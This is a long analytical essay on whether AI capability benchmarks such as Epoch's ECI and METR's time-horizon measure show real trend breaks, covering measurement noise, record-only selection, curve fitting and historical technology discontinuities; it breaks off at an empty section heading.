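Announcements invite a comparison with the previous model, and dividing the gain by the time between the two gives a rate. When the two dates are close together, this rate is extremely noisy. If each score scatters around the line with standard deviation s, and the models came out a time Δ apart, the standard deviation of the rate is

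√2 · s / Δ

When s is 1.2 points and Δ is two months, the standard deviation of the measured rate of progress is about 10 points a year, compared with a trend of 14 points a year. Even if the trend hasn't changed, about one such pair in twelve will show progress at twice the normal rate or more. When the models are a year apart, the standard deviation falls to 1.7 points a year.

The last five steps between record-setters on Epoch AI's line look like this:

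| New record | Days since previous record | Gain in points | Points per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 23 | 2.0 | 32 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 56 | 1.2 | 7 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 28 | 2.3 | 30 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | 49 | 3.2 | 24 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 47 | 0.8 | 6 |

From November 2025 to June 2026, the frontier rose at an average of 17 points a year. Someone who judged the trend by individual steps would have inferred an acceleration in December, a slowdown in February and another acceleration in March.

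The choice of date matters just as much. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd read Anthropic's chart as showing about six months of progress in the two months before Mythos Preview. In a footnote, he allowed another month until full release, which cuts the apparent speed-up from a factor of three to a factor of two. The model's lead over the trend line shrinks less, from four months to three. Anthropic's slope ratio is also sensitive to the choice of date when only one short step follows the breakpoint.

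### What a record-only trend leaves out

As the Fable 5.2 example showed, record-only trends leave out later models that return to the old line. Something similar happened on a small scale in July 2026. The two best models released that month, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, were both slightly more than two points below Epoch's line, or nearly two months behind it. Neither beat Fable 5, so neither affected the fit.

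Adding those two models would lower the fitted rate from 14.2 to 13.5 points a year and lower the line's value for 3 September by 0.9 points. GPT-6 Astra's first score of 166 would then be about six weeks ahead of the trend instead of less than three weeks. But adding only these two would be arbitrary, because a consistent rule, such as taking the best new release of every two-month period, would also add some weak models from earlier years.

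*How to game the METR plot* points out that METR adds models to its chart when it expects them to push the frontier, so a disappointing release may never be tested for a time horizon. Anthropic's trend, like Epoch's, leaves out models that score below the frontier. Claude Opus 4.7, for example, did not count because it scored lower than Mythos Preview, which had come out nine days earlier.

A forecaster who wants to know the best capability available on a given date can reasonably keep only record-setting results. But the forecaster then has to count the months without a new record as months without progress.

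### One developer's line and the industry's

Anthropic compares its models on its own version of the ECI, the AECI. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a set of notes on the Mythos Preview system card, describes the AECI as covering about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. Few results link the internal benchmarks to the public ones, so AECI and ECI scores are not directly comparable. Mythos Preview was clearly above Anthropic's trend on the AECI.

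The technology writer Ramez Naam converted Anthropic's scores to the public scale to plot them alongside those of OpenAI's and Google's models. Zvi reports that Naam found Mythos Preview broke the trend of Anthropic's models but not the industry's. Claude models had consistently been well below OpenAI's, and now one was narrowly ahead. Todd puts the converted score at about 161. Epoch's line is at 159.5 on 7 April, the day of the announcement, so the model would be about 1.5 points, or five weeks, ahead of the industry, which is well within normal scatter.

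According to Zvi, Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research disputed that this analysis was meaningful. One weakness of the conversion is that it is not a second measurement, because Naam's chart used Anthropic's own data. Todd presented the public and internal indices as giving different answers until a reader pointed this out. Also, if Mythos Preview gained mostly on internal benchmarks, its converted score would be higher than the one Epoch would have measured.

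Anthropic's scale may also differ from Epoch's. Todd had heard that Anthropic assigned 130 to the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, whereas Epoch assigns it to the original version, and that Naam's conversion did not fully correct for this. The October version scores 134.3 on Epoch's scale. If Anthropic kept GPT-5 at 150, it stretched a 15.7-point gap to 20 points, and a model ten points above GPT-5 on Epoch's scale would appear nearly 13 points above it on Anthropic's. A score of 161 would then be too high for Mythos Preview, and the model would be even closer to the industry's trend. Its lead in months on Anthropic's own line would not change, because the stretch multiplies the residual and the slope by the same factor.

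Public scores allow a check that needs no conversion. It uses the Epoch AI scores of every model since Claude 3.7 Sonnet that was Anthropic's best when it came out, up to Claude Opus 4.8 in May 2026. A straight line through those scores rises 14.0 points a year, almost exactly as fast as the industry's line but about four points below it. The line doesn't include Claude Fable 5, which came out in June.

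| Claude Fable 5, score 162.5 | Line's value | Residual, points | Residual, months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's line | 158.0 | +4.5 | +3.9 |
| Industry's line | 162.0 | +0.5 | +0.4 |

Fable 5 falls outside a textbook 90% prediction interval of plus or minus 3.2 points around Anthropic's line, but it is an ordinary record on the industry's line. These scores, which Anthropic did not calculate, show the same pattern that Naam described for Mythos Preview, but they can't establish what Mythos Preview would have scored. If Mythos Preview was already as capable as Fable 5 in April, it was about three points above the industry's line, or two and a half months ahead. That lead is larger than Naam's conversion implies but smaller than the four months on Anthropic's chart.

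Greenblatt's doubt about the exact figure of 161 is therefore fair, but Naam's broader conclusion is probably right. Most of the gap on Anthropic's line came from Anthropic catching up after falling behind. That can't continue for long, because it ends once Anthropic has caught up.

Zvi accepts the conversion as meaningful but still thinks Claude models should be compared with earlier Claude models. He thinks Mythos Preview has the same relative weaknesses that held its predecessors back on the ECI, so if it stops trailing despite them, forecasters should expect more from later models. The strength of this argument depends on why the earlier models trailed. Epoch AI cautions that highly specialised models may get low ECI scores despite being very capable in their field, and Todd's best guess is that Anthropic's index contains more coding and agentic tasks, in which a model works through many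 steps on its own. If the old lag came from the mix of benchmarks, a Claude model that matches its rivals on the ECI could be well ahead on coding. If Anthropic instead fixed old weaknesses, the model could gain many points without leading its rivals in any area. The evidence on Mythos Preview is mixed, since it has a large lead in cybersecurity but also made a large gain in reading figures. Either way, Zvi's comparison is right for forecasting Anthropic's next model, while Naam's is better for forecasting the industry's frontier.

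Anthropic's line also mixes models of different sizes. Mythos Preview is larger than the Opus and Sonnet models before it, and Todd infers from its roughly fivefold price that it may be five times as large. A larger model should score above a line through smaller ones even if nothing else has improved. The choice of version alone can also affect the result. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 and the more expensive GPT-5.5 Pro on the same day, and Epoch AI scores them 3.0 points apart, which equals two and a half months of progress at the trend rate. Zvi concludes that Mythos Preview was on trend given its size, but that the newly regained ability to train larger models was itself a break from the trend.

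Combining developers can also create an apparent acceleration that none of them shows individually. Todd found that the combined revenue of the frontier companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annualised eightfold rate in early 2026. OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold, so total growth sped up as Anthropic's share rose. A capability frontier also steepens when a developer that is improving faster overtakes the leader. This effect is unlikely to explain much on the public ECI, where Anthropic's trend is almost parallel to the industry's.

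### Checks before calling it a break

The easiest safeguard is to name the measures before the results arrive. Todd did this in the spring of 2026, when he listed what to watch over the next three months, including Mythos Preview's 80% time horizon and whether the next one or two big releases would also be above the ECI trend. A forecaster who prefers to watch ten independent measures can instead count a result only if it is at least 2.6 standard deviations above its trend, which keeps the chance of any false alarm at about 5%.

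The model should next be retested on fresh tasks. Its score will probably fall somewhat even if it is truly ahead, because it was singled out for its high first score. A small drop is therefore no reason to dismiss the result, though a drop all the way back to the trend line would be.

The comparison across developers works best when the models are of the same tier and each is measured against both its own developer's trend and the industry's. If the new model is ahead of both trends, catching up with the industry can't fully explain the result.

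## Could the trend line be wrong instead of the model?

A model can land far above a trend line because the model is unusual or because the line is in the wrong place, and the residual is the same in both cases. The forecaster has to decide what an unusual model means for later models. But if the line is wrong, the forecast was already off before the model came out, and the forecaster needs to fit a new line.

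### Fitting old models and predicting new ones

A curve nearly always lies closer to the points it was fitted to than to later ones. The fit captures random noise in the old points along with the trend, and the new points have different noise. Statisticians call this overfitting when it is bad enough to spoil the forecast.

Suppose a curve has k adjustable numbers, n past models determine them, and scores scatter around the true trend with variance σ². If the curve has the right general shape, a least-squares fit should have these average squared errors:

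old models: σ² · (1 − k/n)

new models with the same dates: σ² · (1 + k/n)

A straight line has two adjustable numbers, an intercept and a slope. If it is fitted to 11 models, roughly the number METR had in March 2025, its squared error on new models should be 1.4 times its squared error on those 11. For a curve with five adjustable numbers, the ratio is 2.7. Real forecasts do worse because new models have later dates, and the forecast error caused by a wrong slope or curvature grows with every month beyond the last point.

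A forecaster can also measure the problem directly with a held-out test, by fitting the curve to the earlier models only and comparing its forecasts with the later models' results. The usual measures of fit are in-sample, meaning they use the same models the curve was fitted to.

In-sample measures of fit can make a trend line look much more accurate than it is. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, cite an R² of 0.98 for METR's line, which means the line accounts for 98% of the variance in the logarithm of the horizon. Between GPT-2 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the horizon grew by about ten doublings. Points spread evenly over ten doublings have a standard deviation of 2.9 doublings, so the unexplained 2% of the variance corresponds to a typical miss of √0.02 · 2.9, or about 0.4 doublings, which is three months at seven months per doubling. Even with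 an R² of 0.98, then, models can miss the line by as much as many of the gaps that people call breaks.

### The o3 episode

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, METR's original paper from March 2025, put the doubling time for 2019 to 2025 at about seven months. In a check that excluded the shortest tasks, growth from 2023 to 2025 was within 11% of the long-run rate.

On 16 April, OpenAI released o3. METR estimated its horizon at about an hour and a half, 50% longer than that of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had come out 51 days earlier. The trend predicted an increase of 18% over that time.

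Thane Ruthenis, a commentator on AI forecasting, suspected that the trend was overfitted, because the earlier models had seemed to lie almost perfectly on a straight line and the first advance of the frontier after publication missed it. He also thought the dates were arbitrary. OpenAI had announced o3 in December 2024, 98 days after o1. If METR had tested it then, the step from o1 would have implied a model with a 4.6-hour horizon by early May 2025. Nobody had one, so progress would have looked far behind schedule instead of ahead.

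Someone from METR replied that the regression uses public release dates, regardless of when the testing happens. A single estimate could easily be off by a couple of months or a factor of two, for example because a company brought a release forward or because a model worked badly with METR's software. Others said that one data point shouldn't change anyone's forecast much in either direction. One participant noted that the December version of o3 seemed to be a completely different model from the one METR tested, which greatly weakens the December comparison. Ruthenis then refitted the trend without GPT-2 and GPT-3, got a doubling time of about 130 days, found that o3 was basically on that line, and partly withdrew his objection.

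By early May 2025 there were two competing trend lines, and we can use METR's later estimates to decide between them. Both lines in the table start at Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 56 minutes, and METR's estimates are from the original task suite.

| Model | Release in 2025 | Seven-month line | 130-day line | METR's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 16 April | 66 min | 73 min | 94 min |
| GPT-5 | 7 August | 95 min | 134 min | 138 min |
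| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 19 November | 134 min | 234 min | 173 min |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 24 November | 136 min | 240 min | 289 min |

For the three models released after Ruthenis proposed the faster line, that line missed by an average of 0.25 doublings, compared with 0.66 for the seven-month line. In January, METR (2026) put the growth in the nine months since the paper at about sixfold. Doubling every seven months would have given 2.4-fold growth.

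Ruthenis was therefore right that the published rate was too slow for what came next, but overfitting was probably not the reason. A straight line through 11 points has little room to overfit. If anything, this one was too simple, because it fit a single rate to a period in which the rate had changed.

Ruthenis's critics were right about o3 itself. Its miss of 0.5 doublings was hardly larger than the line's typical miss, and the exact size meant little because METR's estimates for o3 varied. METR first put o3 at 94 minutes, then at 78 when it ran the same tasks in new software, and at 121 on the enlarged suite. Measured from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's matching estimates, o3 was 3.6, 1.1 or 5.4 months ahead of the seven-month line, respectively. Dropping two old and doubtful data points improved the forecast, and Ruthenis could have done that without o3.

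Some skeptics made the opposite mistake. *Reactions to METR task length paper are insane*, a 2025 essay, attacked the use of straight lines on graphs to justify short timelines. In 2026 its author added the note "It looks like I was wrong!"

### Tests on models outside the fit

Malo, Yu and Qiu (2026) ran a held-out test on METR's newer data in *The Customer Is the Builder*, a study of whether companies will build software instead of buying it. They fitted the trend only to frontier models released before coding agents arrived in February 2025, then compared it with the eight frontier models that followed. All eight had longer horizons than predicted, and the median ratio of actual to predicted horizon was 3.6. That is 1.8 doublings, or nearly eight months of progress even at the faster recent rate of 129 days per doubling.

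If each model were equally likely to land above or below the line, eight misses on the same side would happen once in 128 tries. But the misses aren't independent, because all eight models are compared with the same line. If its slope is slightly too low, every later model will land above it, and each by more than the last. The result is better read as one strong finding about the slope than as eight separate surprises. Malo and colleagues also warn that the selection of models and changes in the mix of tasks may have affected the result.

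A larger miss involves tasks that models must answer without writing out their reasoning. A forecast based on data from 2019 to April 2026 put the time horizon on these tasks at 7 minutes by 2028 and 30 minutes by the end of the decade. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* reports a result in line with the UK AI Security Institute's estimate of 30 minutes for that model, which was based only on mathematics. GPT-6 Astra came out in September 2026, within five months of the forecast's last data point and about three years ahead of the forecast. The new estimate is rough because the model scored close to the maximum on the tests, but this ceiling effect would have to be enormous to explain a difference of more than fourfold.

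Some held-out tests don't test the trend. When Nguyen and Fithian compared success curves, they held out tasks rather than later models and used no release dates. Their comparison is good evidence about how to estimate each model's horizon, but not about whether the exponential trend will continue, and they say they do not challenge that trend.

### Curves that agree about the past

The choice of curve matters even more than the slope of a line. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* is a Bayesian reanalysis of the enlarged suite. It estimates an ability for each AI model and a difficulty for each task, much as the ECI does for models and benchmarks, and then tries four shapes for the growth of ability over time. A linear rise in ability corresponds to exponential growth of the time horizon. A quadratic lets growth speed up, a power law lets it speed up or slow down, and a saturating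 curve levels off.

All four fitted the data about equally well. Their scores on the standard comparison, which tests how well each predicts an observation from the rest, differed by at most about six points. But they gave very different dates for when AI models will have even odds of completing tasks that take people a month or 125 years. The forecasting group AI Futures has associated the 125-year length with AI that can automate coding.

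| Shape of ability over time | One month, mean | 125 years, mean | 125 years, 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | September 2028 | July 2032 | June 2031 – October 2033 |
| Power law | January 2028 | June 2030 | December 2028 – January 2033 |
| Quadratic | November 2027 | December 2029 | July 2028 – March 2032 |
| Saturating | almost never | almost never | – |

Each interval holds only if its curve has the right shape. A forecaster who can't choose among the first three curves has to allow for dates from roughly mid-2028 to late 2033, and the saturating curve adds the possibility that AI never reaches the forecast milestone. According to the reanalysis, even these intervals are too narrow, because it treats the human working times as exactly known.

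The dates spread out because the target is so far away. From GPT-4 to Claude Opus 4.5, the horizon rose by six and a half doublings. Even if a year means only 2,000 working hours, a 125-year task is another 15 doublings away, so the forecast extends more than twice as far as the data. The leave-one-out comparison is a weak test of such a long extrapolation because it predicts each observation using results from later models, which tests how well a curve fills gaps in the record.

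A METR researcher replied that data going back to 2019 would probably favour the straight line or a power law that speeds up slightly. The reanalysis was then rerun on the old and new data combined. The four shapes still fit about equally well, though all of them fit poorly around a visible bend in the record.

*Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* reached a similar result by another route. It compared an exponential with a hyperbola, a curve that goes to infinity on a finite date, using the Akaike information criterion. For a least-squares fit this is

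AIC = n · ln(average squared error) + 2k

so each extra adjustable number costs two points, and small samples add a further penalty. The exponential got a weight of 0.55 and the hyperbola 0.45, which corresponds to a difference of just 0.4 points. One of these curves predicts that the horizon will be finite forever and the other gives a date for infinity, and the choice was nearly a coin toss. The essay adds that the result is quite sensitive to which models are in the sample.

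Changing the definition of success mostly moves the whole trend line up or down. In the Bayesian reanalysis, an 80% success rate can refer to a task of average difficulty for its length or to a random task of that length. The second definition is stricter and, with a straight trend line, delays the forecast dates for both one-month and 125-year tasks by 20 months. Switching from a quadratic curve to a straight line delays the one-month date by 10 months and the 125-year date by 31. The definition therefore matters more than the shape of the curve for nearby targets, but less for distant ones.

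### A forecast of a plateau

Ge and colleagues took the case against the exponential further. In February 2026 they fitted an S-curve to METR's estimates for 15 frontier models, the last of which was GPT-5.1-Codex-Max:

h = γ · σ(δ₁ · date + δ₂)

Here γ is the ceiling. The curve is steepest at its inflection point, estimated at 6 June 2025, so growth measured in minutes would have been slowing since then. The curve's average squared error was 27, compared with 340 for METR's exponential. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that this comparison is unfair, because they minimised errors in minutes while METR minimised errors in logarithms.

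Measuring error in minutes also makes the fit depend almost entirely on the newest models. A 10% error on a 173-minute horizon adds about 300 to the sum of squared errors, compared with 0.25 for the same error on a 5-minute horizon. An average squared error of 27 means the curve typically misses by about 5 minutes. METR's interval for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max ran from 81 to 411 minutes, so a curve that passes that close to the points is fitting their noise.

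The ceiling of an S-curve is twice its value at the inflection. METR's estimates were 94 minutes for o3 in April 2025 and 109 minutes for Grok 4 in July, so the curve must have been near 100 minutes at its inflection in June, which puts the ceiling at around three and a half hours. Claude Opus 4.5 came out five days after the last model in the fit, and METR published its estimate of 289 minutes in December 2025, seven weeks before the date on the paper. The lower limit of that estimate was 110 minutes, so Opus 4.5 alone did not rule out the ceiling. Claude Opus 4.6 did rule it out, with an estimated horizon of 12 hours and a lower limit of 5.3 hours. METR measured Opus 4.6 on a larger task suite, but the change of suite had raised estimates for recent models by at most 55%, far too little to explain the gap between 12 hours and the ceiling.

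The paper's main model is harder to test. It multiplies two S-curves, one for an AI model's basic ability and one for the contribution of reasoning training. Ge and colleagues prove that this product keeps growing until the last component passes its inflection point, then levels off. When fitted to METR's data, the two curves have inflection points on 21 November 2024 and 6 June 2026. The forecast stays close to METR's exponential until about 3 July 2026 and flattens afterwards.

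METR's series on that suite ends with models from April 2026, so it doesn't cover the relevant months, but the ECI does. The record ECI score rose from 162.5 in June to 174 in November, and revisions to the index explain only a small part of that rise. Since ECI scores rise roughly in line with the logarithm of the time horizon, they should have levelled off if horizons had. The forecast was also too low even before its predicted plateau. A time horizon that starts at Claude 3.7 Sonnet's and doubles every seven months would reach only about five hours by July 2026, less than half of what METR measured for Opus 4.6 in February. This is evidence against the old exponential as much as against the plateau.

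What survives is the paper's more modest claim, that good fits to an exponential are fragile evidence about the future. Ge and colleagues said that they did not aim at a rigorous forecast and that they considered continued exponential growth plausible. METR itself explains that it doesn't fit S-curves because their early part looks like an exponential, so small differences in the data produce wildly different ceilings. The algebra is simple. For an S-curve with ceiling K,

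S-curve ÷ exponential with the same early growth = 1 − h/K

When an S-curve reaches a tenth of its ceiling, it is only 10% below the exponential. The gap grows to a factor of two only at half the ceiling, the curve's inflection point. Since a METR estimate is usually uncertain by about that much, no single model's result could reveal a plateau before growth had already begun to slow.

### How far back should the line go?

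Anyone fitting a straight line still has to choose which model the line starts from. In January 2026, METR published doubling times for three windows. The last column of the table compares Opus 4.6 with a projection from Opus 4.5, as before, but now for all three windows.

| Models since | Doubling time, old suite | Doubling time, new suite | Growth per year, new suite | Lead of Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
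| 2019 | 196 days | 196 days | 3.6-fold | 5.6 months |
| 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 6.9-fold | 2.9 months |
| 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 17-fold | 1.2 months |

The same score can be a clear surprise against one trend line and ordinary scatter around another. The range of data used to fit the line also changes the forecast. Malo and colleagues extended METR's trend to estimate when AI models would reach tasks that take a person a month of work, about 167 hours. They got September 2027 using data since 2023 and November 2028 using data since 2019.

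A long window averages over real changes. If models are spread evenly over the window and the rate changes when a fraction f of it remains, the slope of the fitted line reflects only this share of the change:

3f² − 2f³

If models are spread evenly over a seven-year window, a change in growth rate two years before the end shifts the slope of the fitted trend line by only 20% of the change's true size. METR's models are not spread evenly, so the exact share differs, but the same effect explains why a line fitted from 2019 can miss most of a speed-up in 2024.

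Noise affects a trend line more when the line is fitted to a short window. With a steady flow of releases, halving the window makes the standard error of the slope about 2.8 times as large, because there are half as many models and they span half the time. If five frontier models come out each year and scatter around the line by half a doubling, and the true doubling time is 131 days, then about two-thirds of the time a two-year window will give a doubling time between 119 and 145 days, and a one-year window will give one between 102 and 182. METR published a 95% interval of 107 to 161 days for the window since 2023, but no interval for the window since 2024.

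According to *METR Time Horizons*, METR's original report noted that progress might have sped up in 2024 to a doubling every three to five months, but only six data points supported this. Those six points gave a better forecast than the full record did, but nobody could have known from the fit alone that they would.

### Choosing a window in advance

The safest reasons for choosing a window are independent of the scores, such as data quality. GPT-2 could not use the software that later models worked with, so METR had to enter many of its results as zeros. GPT-3 was no longer available, so METR tested a substitute and gave it GPT-3's date. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* leaves both models out for these reasons. A forecaster could have made the same decision in March 2025, before o3 came out.

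A known change in how companies build models can also justify starting a new trend line. OpenAI's o1-preview, released in September 2024, was the first widely used reasoning model, and a forecaster could start a new line at its release without looking at any time horizons. The date would still be approximate, because Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* places the change in April 2024 on Epoch's own index and in October 2024 on METR's measure.

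A causal reason for choosing a window also helps predict when that window will stop being useful. In a discussion of *METR's preliminary evaluation of o3 and o4-mini*, one participant attributed the speed-up to reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from whether its attempts succeed. The participant expected the trend to break when this training reached diminishing returns or began to work on more realistic tasks, but had no idea when that would be. *METR Time Horizons* predicted a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizable share of computing budgets and could no longer grow faster than the rest of the budget. Someone who adopts a short window for this reason should use its rate to forecast the next few releases, but be much less confident in it for a date three years away.

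Without a specific reason to prefer one fitting window, past forecasts can guide the choice. For each earlier release, the forecaster fits trend lines to the one, two and three years of models available at the time, then records how well each line predicts the models that followed. The test should look as far ahead as the real forecast, since the best window for predicting the next release may not be the best for predicting two years out. With only about a dozen frontier models since 2023, the results will be rough, and the window with the smallest error in the test will look more accurate than it really is because it was picked as the best of several.

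Moving the start date also helps test the trend line. Malo and colleagues did this for the growth of public software packages, shifting their breakpoint by up to six months in each direction. The speed-up remained, although the best-fitting date differed between package registries. If a doubling time changes a lot when the window starts six months earlier, it depends on one or two models. Formal tests for a break also account for someone having searched for the date.

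Whichever period forecasters use to fit the trend, they should choose it before the next score arrives. A forecaster who decided in January 2026 to use data since 2023 would have had to report that Opus 4.6 was about three months ahead of the trend. Choosing after the score came out would have let them defend a lead of five weeks or of more than five months.

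## How often do capability trends really break?

How much a model above the trend line should change a forecast depends on how often trends break. If breaks are rare, most such models are outliers, and their scores should change the forecast little. Many trends have been recorded in other technologies, but few resemble an AI benchmark, and the more relevant measures from AI's own history include only one well-documented break.

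### Jumps in the history of technology

AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) covers 38 trends in technology, from the height of buildings to the speed of messages across the Atlantic. AI Impacts, a research group, wanted to know whether AI is likely to progress in sudden jumps. It measured each jump in years of progress at the previous rate:

jump = (new record − last record) ÷ (old progress per year) − years since last record

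In AI Impacts' own example, a measure has been rising by two units a year, and the last record, 600 units, is five years old. A new record of 800 units is 100 years of progress at that rate, made in five years, so the jump is 95 years. This is close to the residual in time from the first section, but AI Impacts starts from the last record instead of a fitted line, so an unusually low last record makes the next jump look bigger.

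The historical rate of trend breaks depends partly on researchers' judgment. According to AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation*, a researcher decided for each record where the current trend began and whether it was linear or exponential. A researcher also judged which jumps were clear departures from an established trend, since a new point can easily miss a line drawn through sparse or noisy data.

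| Kind of jump | Number of jumps | Trends with at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years or more | 88 | 20 of 38 |
| 100 years or more | 39 | 15 of 38 |
| 10 years or more, clear departure | 20 | 16 of 38 |
| 100 years or more, clear departure | 14 | 12 of 38 |

The 14 jumps in the last row came from ten events, including the first transatlantic telegraph cable and the atomic bomb. On average, 1.4% of the new data points in a trend were jumps of that kind.

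Even these figures are probably too high for technology in general, because AI Impacts searched for jumps. It gathered about 90 suggestions by asking on social media, offering a bounty and searching for images of graphs with abrupt changes, then investigated the ones that looked promising and had usable data. The group calls its result a loose upper bound.

*A prior for technological discontinuities* tries to avoid this bias by starting from 50 technologies on a Wikipedia list. It counts 12 of them as having seen a big jump. Assuming that a third of those 12 would meet AI Impacts' strictest standard, the rate is 4 in 50, or 8%, compared with 32% of AI Impacts' trends. The assumption has some support. Eight of the 50 technologies were also in the AI Impacts study, and a commenter who had worked on that study noted that the group had confirmed jumps in three of them. Still, the 8% depends on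 one person's judgment from reading mostly Wikipedia articles.

A larger problem for AI forecasters is that AI Impacts ignored jumps of less than ten years' progress, or about 140 points on the current ECI trend. It found no jump in its two AI trends, chess ratings and image recognition, although the best chess program of 2008 was four years ahead of trend. A model five months ahead would not have counted either. The study is good evidence that enormous jumps are rare, but it can't show how often a trend jumps by a few months.

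Narrow measures seem to jump more often than broad ones. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) compares 16 trends in single features of products, such as the size of ships, with the other 22 trends. The product-feature trends averaged 4.6 jumps each, and the rest averaged 0.7. If AI is similar, forecasters should expect more jumps on a single benchmark than on an index like the ECI.

### When a jump brings a faster rate

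A forecast depends more on the rate of progress after the jump than on the jump itself. Grace found that the rate of progress had changed sharply at least once in 15 of the 38 trends. AI Impacts gives the rates for several of these trends.

| Trend | Event | Rate before | Rate after | Slope ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest superconducting temperature | new ceramic materials, 1987 | 0.41 K a year | 5.7 K a year | 14 |
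| Flight speed record | Fairey Delta 2 aircraft, 1956 | 16 mph a year | 129 mph a year | 8 |
| Land speed record | first jet-propelled cars | 1.8 mph a year | 164 mph a year | 91 |
| Book production | printing press | doubling in 104 years | doubling in 43 years | 2.4 |

In 14 of the 15 trends, at least one change in the rate of progress coincided with a jump. Grace concludes that a jump is a reason to expect more fast progress, but she adds that this was a quick observation that nobody had measured carefully.

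The 14 out of 15 is also the share of rate changes that came with a jump, whereas a forecaster who has just seen a jump needs the share of jumps that bring a new rate. Of the 20 trends with a jump, 14 had a matching change of rate, compared with at most one of the 18 trends without. The share of individual jumps that brought a new rate could be much lower, because some trends had many jumps. If only one jump in each of the 14 trends brought a new rate, the share would be 14 of 88, or 16%.

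Part of the link comes from how AI Impacts measured jumps. When records are far apart, a faster rate of progress looks like a jump at the next record. The Fairey Delta 2 was 19 years ahead of the old trend, but progress at eight times the old rate would produce the same lead in less than three years.

A jump and a faster rate of improvement can also arrive together when a faster-improving technology has to pass some threshold before it counts towards the trend. Early aircraft improved faster than ships but could not fly far enough to cross the Atlantic. By the time they could, in 1919, they were about four times as fast as the best liners. The speed record for crossing the ocean jumped, and from then on it rose at the rate aircraft improved.

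However, a faster rate may not last. The Egyptians built five pyramids in about a century, each setting a new height record, and then nobody built anything taller for nearly four thousand years.

### The acceleration of 2024

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tests for a break in four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's 50% time horizon, an index of mathematics benchmarks, and an index based on WeirdML V2, a test of machine-learning programming. Epoch fitted eight curves to each measure. In the table, t is the time in years since the first model, and the other letters are constants to estimate.

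| Curve | Formula | Rate of progress |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | a + b·t | constant |
| Reasoning split | one line for reasoning models, one for the rest | differs between the two groups |
| Piecewise line | one line with at most one breakpoint | changes once or never |
| Log-augmented line | a + t·(b + c·ln t) | rises slowly |
| Quadratic | a + b·t + c·t² | rises steadily |
| Power law | a + b·(t + t₀)ᵖ, with p > 1 | rises |
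| Exponential | a + b·eᶜᵗ | rises ever faster |
| Hyperbola | a + b/(t₀ − t) | becomes infinite at t₀ |

Epoch used repeated held-out tests to compare the curves, adding one more model to the fit each time. It decided in advance to judge the curves mainly by their errors over the next six months. It also prepared the data in four ways, for example with only record-setters or with every main release from three leading developers, and reached the same broad conclusions with all four.

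The reasoning split performed best overall on the ECI, the time horizon and the mathematics index. Reasoning models made a one-off jump, then improved two to three times as fast as the others. A single straight line did best on WeirdML, which allows a model only five attempts and no outside tools. Epoch suggests that developers had not trained their models for such conditions. But the WeirdML data begin only about a year before the first reasoning models, so a break could easily have gone unnoticed.

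Epoch could not determine the new rate precisely. It dropped one observation or a block of days at a time and checked whether a different curve then fit best. On each measure, several upward-bending curves fit almost as well as the best one. As with METR's data, curves that fit the past similarly implied different future rates.

Held-out tests also can't remove hindsight from the comparison. Epoch chose its candidate curves in April 2026, when everyone knew that reasoning models had arrived in 2024, and nobody could have proposed the winning curve in early 2024.

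An earlier Epoch AI analysis of 17 record-setting models estimated the date of the break from the data. In the best fit, the ECI rose by 8.3 points a year before April 2024 and 15.5 afterwards, a slope ratio of 1.85 with a 90% interval of 1.3 to 3.1. The Bayes factor was 5.7, meaning the data were 5.7 times as probable with a break as without one. The probability of a break still depends on the prior. A Bayes factor of 5.7 raises a 10% prior to 39% and a 50% prior to 85%.

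When o1-mini came out in September 2024, Epoch AI's trend line for reasoning models (14 points a year) was 4.7 points above the older line (6 points a year), or nearly nine months of progress at the old rate. By June 2026 the gap was about 18 points. A forecaster who had treated the first reasoning models as a one-time jump, with progress continuing at the old rate, would have been 13.5 points too low by then, almost a year of progress at the new rate.

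The first model after the break, o1-mini, did not stand out. It scored 136.6, inside the 90% prediction interval around the older line, and the interval's upper limit was 137.7. Three months later, o1 scored 142.7, well above the limit, which had risen to 139.2. Epoch drew the interval with hindsight, so a forecaster at the time would have had less data.

The break is better established than its cause. *I'm confused by the change in the METR trend* gives two reasons to doubt that reasoning models caused it. METR's faster trend began around February or March 2024, half a year before OpenAI released o1-preview, and it includes several models without built-in reasoning. The early date could come from the fitting method. If progress jumps and then speeds up, a continuous line with one bend has to bend before the jump to reach the higher scores. Epoch's two ECI lines, for example, cross in early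 February 2024 when extended backwards.

On Epoch's scale, the highest score among models without reasoning training rose by 0.3 points between GPT-4 in March 2023 and Claude 3 Opus in February 2024, then by 11 points in the following year. Either something besides reasoning had already sped up progress, or GPT-4's score is too high, which is possible because its uncertainty interval spans nine points. Epoch says the split between reasoning models and other models is not clean, because developers also began to use more reinforcement learning and more computation per answer within the same few months.

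The three measures that sped up are also not independent, because they all lean heavily on programming and mathematics, where a computer can check answers automatically and reinforcement learning works well. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y* adds that the ECI and the time horizon may share a measurement artifact. Epoch's result is strong evidence of faster progress on tasks of this kind, but weaker evidence about work that is hard to check.

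### What a known cause adds

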